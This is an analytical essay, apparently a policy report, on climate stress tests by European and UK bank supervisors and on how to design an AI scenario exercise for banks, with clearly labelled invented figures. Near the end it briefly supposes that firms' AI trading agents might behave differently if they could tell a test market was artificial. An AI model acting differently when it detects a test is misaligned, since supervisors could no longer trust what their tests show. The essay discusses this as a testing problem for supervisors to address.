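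The Spanish bank ABANCA was the first to pay a penalty. The ECB charged it €187,650 for being 65 days late in assessing which climate and environmental risks were large enough to matter to it, according to Banque de France's *ECB imposes periodic penalty payments on ABANCA* (2025). In February 2026, the ECB charged the French bank Crédit Agricole €7,551,050 for being 75 days late with the same kind of assessment (ECB, 2026). That is about €100,700 a day, compared with about €2,900 for ABANCA. When setting penalties, the ECB considers a bank's daily turnover, how serious the breach is and how long it lasts.

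Crédit Agricole expressed "incomprehension" and said that climate risk was immaterial for the group as a whole, according to Space Daily's *ECB fines French bank for climate risk failures*. The bank blamed the delay on the amount of detail the ECB wanted. It may be right that the risk is immaterial, but the assessment was meant to determine that.

Neither bank's penalty was for its stress test results. According to Mondaq, the ECB penalises banks for failing to meet a requirement, not for projecting large losses. A bank that did the required work on time could therefore report high losses without fear of a penalty.

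### The Bank of England's work on capital

When the Bank of England published the CBES results, it promised to study whether its capital rules covered climate risk properly. It received more than 60 research submissions and held a conference in October 2022. The resulting report (Bank of England, 2023) made no policy changes. The trade publication edie presented this as a postponement in *Bank of England delays climate risk related changes to frameworks*.

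The report distinguished capability gaps from regime gaps. A firm has a capability gap when it cannot measure a risk. There is a regime gap if the capital rules would not capture the risk even if the firm could measure it, for example because the rules are based on past losses and use a horizon of about a year.

Some commentators wanted the rules to use a longer horizon. The Bank replied that the one-year horizon reflects how long a firm may need to raise new capital after a loss, and that it was not clear why this should take longer after a climate loss. This argument is reasonable for a single bank but weaker for a sudden change in climate policy, when many banks might need new investors at the same time.

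The Bank also rejected calls for extra capital against assets that depend on carbon-intensive energy. The risk from those assets would depend on government policies that were still unclear, and the losses might fall outside the period that capital rules cover.

The CBES could not settle these questions, partly because of its design. The Bank of England said the results were unsuitable for setting capital because they assumed fixed balance sheets, although firms would have time to reduce their risks, and because firms' estimates varied too much. The Bank had accepted both features because the exercise was for learning. It then decided not to run another climate exercise in the near term, so that firms could act on its feedback. It therefore lacked the better evidence it would need to change the rules. In September 2025, more than three years after the CBES results, the Bank's *Climate-scenario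 analysis and stress testing* still described the FPC as considering how to include climate risk in its stress tests.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, replaced its 2019 guidance on 3 December 2025, the day that Kotz and colleagues retracted their paper. Under the new guidance, *Enhancing banks' and insurers' approaches to managing climate-related risks* (2025), firms should be able to show how climate scenario results inform their business decisions. They had six months to compare their practices with the guidance and plan how to close any gaps, but they did not have to close them in that time.

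The PRA softened its draft after consulting with firms. For distant horizons, firms may rely more on written scenarios and less on precise figures, which makes sense given how poorly banks projected losses over 30 years. The PRA also dropped a proposal that firms use cautious proxies where data or models are inadequate, and now lets them use any appropriate proxy if they understand its limits. That change is harder to defend, because a cautious proxy gives a bank a reason to replace it with real data.

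### Did firms improve because of the tests?

Recent evidence of banks' progress is mixed. In 2025 the ECB said banks had made significant progress and many more now used advanced practices, according to ESG Today's *ECB Fines Spanish Bank ABANCA for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations*. That December, the Prudential Regulation Authority called progress in the UK "uneven". In November 2026 the ECB said banks still struggled to build climate risk into their risk management and transition planning. It will review their transition planning in 2027, according to ABC Color's *El BCE advierte a bancos que el impacto de los conflictos tardará* (2026).

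It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the tests, because the ECB had published its expectations in 2020, two years before its test, and imposed binding deadlines afterwards. A bank with a good climate framework in 2025 might have built it in response to any of these, or to the threat of a penalty. The test helped show supervisors and banks where the weaknesses were, but the deadlines gave banks a stronger reason to fix them.

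Comparing the UK with the euro area could help separate these effects, since the PRA has relied mainly on guidance and discussions with firms. But the two supervisors do not score firms on the same scale. The ECB could also compare the 41 banks that projected losses in 2022 with the 63 that did not. The 41 were more advanced from the start, so the ECB would need to measure how much each group had improved by 2025.

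### Manageable losses can sound like safety

Some readers took the CBES results as evidence that banks and insurers were safe. ISS's *Preparing for a Climate Transition* (2022) put the cost of late action to the UK financial system at about £290 billion, but added that the exercise had not found a threat to firms' solvency. By contrast, *Bank of Englands Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2022), from the environmental think tank Green Alliance, warned that even absorbable losses could leave firms vulnerable to further shocks and so threaten financial stability.

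Both could find support in the Bank of England's report, which called the costs of a transition "bearable" but warned about later shocks. However, the CBES did not measure everything needed to judge solvency. The Bank did not try to estimate the full effect on firms' income and capital, and it left out detailed projections of risk-weighted assets.

That omission could matter a great deal. For example, a bank with £10 billion of equity and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 10%. A loss of £1 billion lowers the ratio to 9%. If the bank's remaining loans also become riskier and its risk-weighted assets rise to £115 billion, the ratio falls to 7.8%. The CBES focused on the loss and largely left out the rise in risk-weighted assets, which more than doubles the fall in the ratio in this example.

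The ECB's test was no better suited to judging solvency. It asked banks for expected losses, but banks hold capital to absorb unexpected ones. In the survey by Usherwood and Liesegang, 64% of banks thought it was too early to include unexpected losses, mainly because their methods were immature. The ECB did warn, next to its €70 billion total, that the figure understated the risk.

A supervisor can make false reassurance less likely by stating its conclusion more narrowly. "Projected credit losses were smaller than banks' expected profits" would be easier to defend than "the costs are bearable". The supervisor should also state what the test left out in the same paragraph, because many readers will see only the summary.

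### A learning exercise with a critical headline

Banks had a different complaint about the ECB. Usherwood and Liesegang welcomed the learning exercise but objected that the ECB's announcement focused on banks' shortcomings and paid too little attention to problems that banks could not solve alone, such as poor public data and the limits of the scenarios.

The ECB's announcement, *Banks must sharpen their focus on climate risk* (2022), called the test a learning exercise for both banks and supervisors, but nearly all its criticism concerned banks. Andrea Enria, who chaired the ECB's supervisory board, said banks "must urgently step up efforts".

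The ECB had already answered part of this complaint in its full report. It acknowledged that the lack of common EU rules on energy ratings and emissions disclosure made it harder for banks to collect data, but noted that in each area it assessed, at least some banks had coped well. The second point is a good reply on governance and modelling, which banks control, but is less convincing on Scope 3 emissions, where even a diligent bank depended on what its borrowers disclosed.

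The tone could also make banks more guarded in future exercises, if they give candid answers and then read mainly about their failings. But a supervisor that finds most banks have no climate stress-testing framework should say so. The ECB could have kept the criticism and added a list of what it and lawmakers needed to fix.

### When a major central bank leaves

The NGFS depends on central banks choosing to take part. The US Federal Reserve ran its own pilot climate exercise but left the network in January 2025. CeFPro Connect, an industry site for risk managers, contrasts the ECB's move towards enforcement with the Federal Reserve's decision to roll back climate work amid political pressure.

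The NGFS scenarios remain public, so US banks can still use them, but the network has lost the Federal Reserve as a contributor and critic. International banks may also have to meet detailed climate expectations from the European Central Bank while US supervisors ask for much less. Results become harder to compare across countries as more supervisors leave the network or write their own scenarios.

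A shared set of AI scenarios would be even more vulnerable to a US withdrawal. Most leading AI developers are American, and US authorities are best placed to obtain information from them about outages, spare capacity and security flaws. Without that information, European supervisors would depend on whatever the companies chose to tell them or had agreed in contracts to disclose.

Supervisors could prepare for this by publishing the scenarios' data and computer code, so that others could maintain them if a member left. A narrow purpose would help too. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's consultation, 20 respondents argued that firms should also have to assess how their own activities affect the climate. The regulator replied that its job was to keep firms safe and protect insurance policyholders. Similarly, a group that studied only financial losses and disruption from AI would be easier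 to defend than one that also took a view on how fast companies should develop AI.

### What should follow from an AI exercise?

Banks disagreed so widely in the CBES that supervisors should not use projected loan losses from a first AI exercise to set capital requirements. They can act on the results in other ways.

| AI risk | Suitable consequence |
|---|---|
| **Loans to AI companies and data centres** | A limit on concentrated lending, and capital requirements later if ordinary stress tests can estimate the losses |
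| **Loans to companies that AI could displace** | Feedback and a better assessment of the largest borrowers |
| **Failure of an AI provider** | A deadline for a working fallback, followed by another test |
| **Cyberattacks that use AI** | A deadline for repairing the weakness, with inspections |

The Bank of England suggested that limits on concentration might cope with uncertainty better than capital requirements for individual firms. To apply such a limit, a supervisor needs to know how much a bank has lent, but not how likely the borrowers are to default. For example, if lending to data-centre developers were capped at 15% of a bank's capital, a bank with £10 billion of capital could lend them at most £1.5 billion. Even if every developer defaulted and the bank recovered half the money, it would lose £750 million, or 7.5% of its capital.

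Such a limit treats safe and risky developers alike. It could also push lending towards private credit funds that the supervisor does not oversee. If supervisors imposed it suddenly, many banks might stop refinancing data centres at the same time and cause the defaults they feared. Introducing the limit gradually and applying it only to new lending would reduce that danger.

The ECB has already warned that the growing debts of AI-related companies could eventually affect banks, in its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers in November.

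Supervisors could also require more capital from a bank with poor controls over AI, without estimating how much AI will cost it. For example, a bank that cannot list the AI models behind its lending decisions is riskier than one that can. Supervisors would have to judge how much capital to add, but the bank could remove the extra requirement by fixing the problem. The Bank of England similarly said of climate risk that firms without effective controls might need more capital.

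Banks need to repair operational weaknesses. The ECB's supervisory plans for 2027–29 include cybersecurity inspections, simulated attacks under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and checks on banks' dependence on cloud providers, according to l'Adige's *Bce, fra le priorità la preparazione delle banche a minacce cyber*. It will also assess how banks respond to cyberattacks that use AI. The ECB regularly orders banks to fix other faults. In 2026 it imposed new measures of this kind on 78 banks, mostly for credit risk and governance, and said it would enforce them if serious problems persisted, according to *EZB*, a report from the Austrian news outlet trend.

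Deadlines could still make banks less candid. A bank that reports that its fallback takes five days to start will have to pay for a better one, so it has a reason to report one day instead. The supervisor could counter this with surprise drills. A bank that had reported five days would get time to improve, while one that had reported one day but took five in the drill would face a penalty for the false report. The ECB's climate penalties are a partial precedent, because they applied to missing work and not to bad results.

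### Publishing results without helping attackers

Publishing aggregate results protected firms from embarrassment in the climate exercises, but it may not be enough to protect them from attack in an AI exercise. If only seven large lenders took part, and the published results showed that most of them rely on one AI provider and need a week to replace it, attackers would know which company to target.

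Publishing nothing would also cause problems, because firms outside the exercise could not learn from it and lawmakers could not judge whether the supervisor had acted. The solution is to give different readers different information.

| Information | Who should receive it | When |
|---|---|---|
| **A firm's own results** | The firm | Immediately |
| **A flaw in a provider's system** | The provider, the firms that use it and the national cybersecurity authority | Immediately |
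| **How many firms share a provider** | Participating firms and relevant authorities, with the provider named only where necessary | Once the supervisor has checked the figures |
| **The scenario, what it left out and general lessons** | The public | With the main report |
| **How many firms failed and how many have since fixed the problem** | The public | After the deadline for repairs |

Similarly, security researchers often report a software flaw to its maker first and publish the details once users have had time to install a fix. A supervisor would also need a final date for publication, or a slow firm could keep an embarrassing result secret indefinitely. If the weakness still existed on that date, the supervisor could publish the number of firms affected without describing the weakness itself.

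Naming penalised banks raises the same problem. When the ECB penalised ABANCA and Crédit Agricole over late climate assessments, it named them. This did them no harm beyond the embarrassment and the cost, because nobody can exploit a late climate assessment. But naming a bank that had failed to repair its defences against AI-enabled attacks could invite an attack. The supervisor should still charge the penalty at once, but name the bank only after checking that the repair works.

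## An AI scenario exercise designed from the climate lessons

By late 2026 the Bank of England had several AI scenario projects under way, and members of Parliament had been pressing it to do more. None of the projects combined the features that made the CBES useful, but together they supply much of what a fuller exercise would need.

### Parliament's recommendation and the Bank's reply

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Bank and the FCA, opened an inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025. It received 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). During the inquiry, an outage at Amazon's cloud business took Lloyds Banking Group and several other companies offline.

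In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the Treasury Committee said that the Bank and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" so that firms would be ready for AI-driven market shocks. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's FPC, had already told the MPs that an AI-specific market stress test would be valuable, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026).

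Breeden replied on 1 April. The letter rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach and described three strands of work:

- Bank staff were analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets.
- The Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests.
- With foreign counterparts, it was preparing simulations of AI trading agents, to find out when they would herd and whether better-designed objectives would stop them.

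Breeden agreed with the MPs that stress tests were a valuable way to study AI, but they disagreed over who should take part. The committee wanted firms to be better prepared, which modelling by central bank economists does not achieve on its own. The cyber tests do involve firms, but the letter contained neither a date for them nor a commitment to an exercise devoted to AI.

The Bank also had a reasonable case for going slowly. The FPC had just found that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, so a large exercise that spring might have tested systems that banks hardly used. Breeden said the staff scenarios would help the Bank's wider stress tests cover a broad range of AI outcomes.

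Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" and directed most of her criticism at the Treasury, CNA reported. The argument resumed in July, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears of cyberattacks. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the MP Bobby Dean asked Andrew Bailey what the Bank had failed to foresee. Bailey answered that even the developers had not expected such rapid progress, and called the committee's report "very helpful and very good". This is a fair defence of the Bank's forecasting, but it also supports the committee's case, because firms that cannot predict when a risk will grow have more reason to prepare early.

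### What the Bank has published since

The Bank of England's July 2026 report quantified one scenario in which investors decide that AI will be less productive and less profitable than they had hoped. US share prices fall by 45% over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar loses value. Higher borrowing costs account for about half of the resulting 2.2-point fall in UK output, and lower share prices account for about 36%.

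Bank staff compared the damage with the recession scenarios in the Bank's 2024 and 2025 stress tests instead of asking banks to estimate their losses. They found that those scenarios already covered effects of this size, and noted that UK banks had withstood them. This shortcut saves a great deal of work, but its reliability depends on which effects the scenario includes. US and UK government bond markets kept working throughout, and the Bank said the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure.

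The scenario also covers only the case in which AI falls short of expectations. The report left the effects of AI on jobs to later work, so the Bank has not produced comparable figures for a case in which AI performs very well and displaces workers and companies.

For cyber risk, the same report describes three possible futures, which depend on how fast AI's hacking abilities improve, how soon attackers obtain them and how quickly firms repair their software. In the best case, defenders stay ahead, although constant repairs strain their staff and sometimes cause outages. In the middle case, the largest firms cope, but trouble at a shared supplier stops several of them at once. In the worst case, unrepaired flaws accumulate until a system-wide attack becomes much more likely. The Bank attached no probabilities or losses to these cases. As evidence that the extra repair work is real, it noted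 that Mozilla had fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its usual number.

In October, an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. The Bank's 2027 operational resilience test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to an AI-related disruption and restore their services. Business Quarter reported a separate exercise, due in December, on how the financial authorities would coordinate if several AI-related incidents happened at once.

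The current private markets exercise already includes a fall in AI valuations and a setback to AI's development as part of a wider recession, according to Claims Journal.

The table compares this work with the CBES.

| Exercise | Who estimates the effects | Shared scenario | Second round | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CBES** | Banks and insurers | Yes | Yes | Aggregate losses and responses |
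| **Fall in AI share prices, July 2026** | Bank staff | Staff only | No | Headline effects on the economy |
| **Three cyber futures, July 2026** | Bank staff, in words | Staff only | No | Descriptions without losses |
| **Private markets exercise** | Participating firms | Yes, with AI as one part | Yes | Due in 2027 |
| **2027 operational test** | Participating firms | Yes | Unclear | Still to come |
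| **Simulated AI investors** | AI agents in a model | Yes, under controlled conditions | Repeated decisions over time | A report is planned |

The work is strongest on operational failures and on a loss of confidence in AI. The largest gap is in the risk most like transition risk. None of these exercises has lenders estimate what they would lose if AI took over the work their borrowers sell. An exercise modelled on the CBES would be most useful for this risk.

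### An illustrative exercise: the question and the participants

**Every number in the exercise below is invented** unless the text names a source for it. The invented numbers illustrate how the parts fit together and are not estimates of real risk.

The supervisor asks how much more lenders would lose if AI took over routine office work in two years instead of eight, and whether banks could keep payments running if their main AI provider failed.

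Six banks, four insurers and three private credit funds take part. The supervisor includes the funds because they lend to many of the same software and service companies as the banks, and would be obvious alternative lenders if the banks stopped lending. The supervisor also invites two AI providers and an outsourcing company that supplies banks with temporary staff.

The supervisor leaves a fall in AI share prices to the Bank's existing scenario, because it would hurt different lenders.

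### Three scenarios at different speeds

| All figures invented | Gradual displacement | Fast displacement | Provider outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time for the change to happen** | 8 years | 2 years | 3 days |
| **Cost of AI for work that costs £1 when a person does it** | Falls from 80p to 20p | Falls from 80p to 20p | Unchanged |
| **Total revenue from selling customer support, bookkeeping and translation** | Halves by year 8 | Halves by year 2 | Unchanged |
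| **Peak unemployment** | 5.5% | 8.5% | Unchanged |
| **House prices at their lowest** | No fall | 15% below the start | Unchanged |
| **AI services** | Normal | Normal | Four of the six banks lose their main model |

The two displacement scenarios both cover eight years and reach the same AI cost and industry revenue, so the difference between their losses comes from speed. Gradual displacement is the benchmark. In the fast scenario, the change is over by year 2, and borrowers have six more years to recover or fail.

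Year 1 begins when large companies start cancelling contracts with outside suppliers of office work. The supervisor gives no calendar date or probability. In the fast scenario, it tells investors to assume that nobody saw the change coming, so share prices fall at the start and defaults follow later.

The unemployment path is the weakest part of the design because it rests almost entirely on judgement. Supervisory staff would therefore recalculate the banks' totals with unemployment peaks of 7% and 10% (both also invented) and publish all three results.

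### What the supervisor fixes and what firms choose

| The supervisor fixes | Firms choose |
|---|---|
| The paths in the scenarios | How each borrower's sales and profits respond |
| Balance sheets, for the first estimate of losses | Their responses, which they report on a separate form |
| Which kinds of work AI takes over | Which of their borrowers sell that work |
| A few identical cases | The PD and LGD in each case |
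| A standard formula for a sample of 50 loans (invented) | Their own method for all other loans |

The standard formula is deliberately crude. A borrower's annual PD rises by two percentage points for every 10% of revenue it loses, and LGD is always 50%. A company that starts with a PD of 2% and loses half its revenue therefore has a PD of 12%, and the expected loss on a £1 million loan is £60,000. These figures are invented too, and the formula is probably wrong for any particular company, but it allows the sampled loans to be compared across banks.

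Banks report losses year by year for the first three years and give a single total for the remaining five.

The exercise takes 20 weeks: eight for the first answers, three for staff to check them, three for the second round and six to prepare the results. This invented timetable is less than half as long as the CBES took, and is realistic only because the exercise covers a few kinds of work and has no 30-year projection.

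### The same cases for every firm

**A loan to a bookkeeping company.** The company keeps accounts for 4,000 small businesses and owes £20 million. When clients can have AI do the work, some leave and some stay with the company, which begins to use AI itself. Each bank estimates the chance of default in the first two years of fast displacement. Three of the six banks' invented answers might look like this:

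| All figures invented | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clients the company keeps** | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| **PD over two years** | 4% | 15% | 35% |
| **LGD** | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| **Expected loss** | £0.3 million | £1.5 million | £4.2 million |
| **Expected loss if every bank assumes 60% of clients stay** | £1.0 million | £1.5 million | £2.2 million |

Bank C's first estimate is 13 times Bank A's. When both banks make the same assumption about clients, it is a little over twice as high. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether established bookkeepers can keep their clients, which the banks could investigate by talking to some of them. The rest comes from the banks' credit models and their estimates of how much they could recover.

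In the mortgage example, an invented couple owe £240,000 on a home worth £300,000, and one of them works in customer support. In the fast scenario, that person loses the job in year 1 and the home's value falls to £255,000, so the loan rises from 80% to 94% of the home's value. In the gradual scenario, the job lasts until year 6 and the home's value does not fall. Each bank states how long it expects the person to be out of work and whether it would accept lower payments in the meantime. The exercise includes a mortgage because households can owe banks far more than bookkeeping companies do.

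In this scenario, a bank loses its AI fraud-screening model for three days. The bank processes 2 million payments a day. The model normally sends 1% of them to staff for checking, but the older system that replaces it sends 5%, or 100,000 a day. The bank's 250 trained staff can each check 120 payments a day, or 30,000 in total. The other 70,000 have to wait or go through unchecked.

If 1% of those 70,000 daily payments are fraudulent and the average payment is £500, releasing them all costs about £350,000 a day. That cost will rise once criminals discover that nobody is checking. Holding the payments delays all of them, and some will be wages or house purchases. Banks could reasonably give different answers to this invented case, and the supervisor would learn which of them had already decided who makes that choice. Each bank then applies the outage to its own systems and tests part of its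 answer in a drill.

### The second round

Staff now compare the plans and tell participants about the conflicts between them, without naming firms. All the figures in the table are invented.

| What the first answers showed | What the supervisor asks next |
|---|---|
| Of £5 billion of loans to exposed companies that fall due in year 1, lenders plan not to renew £4 billion, and other lenders would take on only £1 billion | Which borrowers would you renew if nobody else would lend to them? |
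| Four banks expect to hire a total of 1,400 temporary staff to check payments, all from the same company, which can supply 500 | Which payments would you stop if you got a third of the people you planned for? |
| Banks expect £300 million from insurance after the outage, but insurers expect to pay £60 million | Which policies have you each read differently? |

The first conflict leaves £3 billion of loans without a lender. If half of that debt defaults and lenders recover half of the defaulted amount, they lose £750 million that they left out of their first answers. Some lenders may decide that renewing loans is cheaper. If they do, the supervisor should check whether they have all named the same "safe" borrowers, because the other borrowers would still fail.

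The banks would not see the staffing conflict, since each has a sensible contract with a real supplier. This helps explain why the supervisor invited the outsourcing company.

### How the results would look

The public report would open with a short table, again **with invented figures**.

| Banks' projected loan losses | Gradual displacement | Fast displacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | £0.9 billion | £2.1 billion |
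| **Mortgages and consumer loans** | £1.6 billion | £5.4 billion |
| **Total over eight years** | £2.5 billion | £7.5 billion |
| **Part of the total lost in the first three years** | £0.6 billion | £5.5 billion |
| **Highest estimate for the bookkeeping loan, divided by the lowest** | 5 | 13 |

The sentence beneath it might read, "Banks projected that rapid displacement would cost them £5 billion more than gradual displacement, but they disagreed widely about individual borrowers, and the figures leave out falling share prices, cyberattacks and the funds' own losses." A journalist could copy that sentence alone and still give a fair account.

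The report would show the effect of lenders' responses separately from these losses. It would also give the scenario, the version and date of the research behind each assumption, and the full range of answers to the cases. Each participant would receive its own results privately. The supervisor would keep the number of banks that failed the outage test confidential until the repair deadline, and would not use the loan losses to set capital requirements.

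### AI systems that change during the exercise

Parts of this design would fail even if every firm did its best, partly because AI is developing so quickly. METR, an independent research organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. According to the Bank of England, METR estimated by early 2026 that this length had doubled about every four months since 2023. At that rate, it would more than double during a 20-week exercise and would have grown nearly sevenfold over the 11 months of the CBES.

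The displacement scenarios can remain usable despite this, because they specify lost revenue and not what a particular model can do. Banks' answers about outages can go out of date more easily. For example, a bank might report in week 8 that its fallback model works, and the supplier might replace that model in week 12.

Frequent automatic tests would suit this problem better. A bank would keep a fixed set of tasks, such as past payments with known outcomes, and run them every time a supplier changed a model. It would tell the supervisor only when the results moved by more than an agreed amount. For attacks, the Bank of England already has CBEST, in which testers imitate real attackers, and is updating it to reflect what attackers can now do. Neither kind of test would estimate loan losses, but both could examine the system a bank is using at the time.

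### Providers outside the supervisor's reach

The exercise relies on AI providers to say how much spare capacity they have and how quickly they could recover, but they have little obligation to answer unless the Treasury designates them as critical. The Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. In April the Treasury minister Lucy Rigby said only that the government expected to make its first decisions during the year. Some providers may cooperate anyway, and Google told the MPs it was already prepared for the regime.

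Designation would not solve everything. A provider based abroad may have to follow its own government's orders in a crisis, and a British supervisor cannot test for that on its own. Open-weight models are also a problem because their developers publish the files needed to run them, so no company could switch off a modified copy that criminals were using.

A disconnection drill is suitable because a bank can run it without the provider's help. The bank blocks its own link to the AI service for an afternoon and measures what stops. This shows how much the bank depends on the service, but not whether the substitute could handle everyone else's customers at the same time. To test that, supervisors need joint exercises with providers and foreign authorities. October's cloud simulation is a domestic first step towards these.

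Real outages are another source of evidence. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank pointed to recent failures at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on one provider. After each failure, supervisors could ask every bank the same few questions about what stopped and for how long. The answers would be more reliable than a bank's predictions about a hypothetical outage.

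### Several channels at once

The exercise tests displacement and the outage separately so that firms can tell which caused a loss, but in reality each could make the other worse. In the fast scenario, the outsourcing company that supplies temporary staff has probably replaced many of its own people with AI. When the banks' AI provider fails, the company may have 100 people to send instead of the hypothetical 500, and its own AI may run on the same provider. Adding the two sets of results together would leave out the effect of this interaction.

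The Bank of England warned in its November 2026 report that several weaknesses in the financial system were increasingly likely to cause trouble at the same time, partly because AI companies' borrowing was creating more links between lenders and markets. For example, a cyberattack during a fall in AI shares might stop a fund from selling assets to repay its lenders.

No exercise could cover every combination. The FPC's four AI channels alone can combine in 11 ways, and including a fall in AI shares or a wave of displaced workers would add more. Supervisors could narrow the list with a reverse stress test, which starts from a disaster and works backwards. They would ask each bank what would have to happen for it to miss a full day of payments and run short of cash in the same week. If several banks named the same pair of events, that pair would be worth testing in a system-wide exercise with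 several rounds. The authorities would also need to rehearse their own part, as they plan to do in December, because they may have to decide whether to close a market while their usual communications are down.

### Reactions too fast for a questionnaire

An exercise with written answers assumes that a person decides what a firm will do. In the Bank and FCA's October survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions. Some firms belong to both groups. Only 2% used agents with broad autonomy, and Bailey told MPs in July that AI agents in trading were "more talk than actuality". Questionnaires therefore still cover most of what firms do, but that could change quickly. Breeden said in June that having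 a person oversee every action an agent takes was unlikely to be realistic, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

Simulation is the natural alternative. *Project Logos* (2026), a poster from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes a simulation that the BIS is developing with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Agents based on large language models manage portfolios in an artificial market, alongside simpler investors that follow fixed rules. Researchers can give both groups the same news and constraints and see whether the language models make more similar choices than the simpler investors do. They also plan to examine whether the agents amplify a crisis and which interventions change their behaviour.

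The comparison with rule-based investors is valuable because people and simple programs herd too. If both groups sold at the same time, the language models would not be the cause. But Logos studies investors who allocate money between assets, so it may be of little use for studying systems that trade many times a second. The results will also depend on which models the agents use. A simulation that runs every agent on the same model would exaggerate herding, while one with 20 different models would probably understate it. The survey's finding that three providers supply 54% of models could help researchers choose a realistic mix.

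Firms' agents differ from those in a research project, so supervisors would eventually have to test the agents that firms actually use. An agent might behave differently if it could tell that the market was artificial. Firms could reduce that risk by replaying real market data and comparing the agent's choices in the test with its choices in live trading on similar days.

Customers' AI agents could cause trouble even at a bank that used none itself. The FPC warned that autonomous systems might move deposits faster and leave banks and regulators less time to respond. As an invented example, suppose a bank has £40 billion in instant-access accounts and customers' agents control 15% of it. If the agents all found a better rate on the same morning, £6 billion could leave by noon. A questionnaire could establish how much cash the bank could raise by then, and a drill could check the answer, but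 only a simulation could indicate whether the agents would move together.
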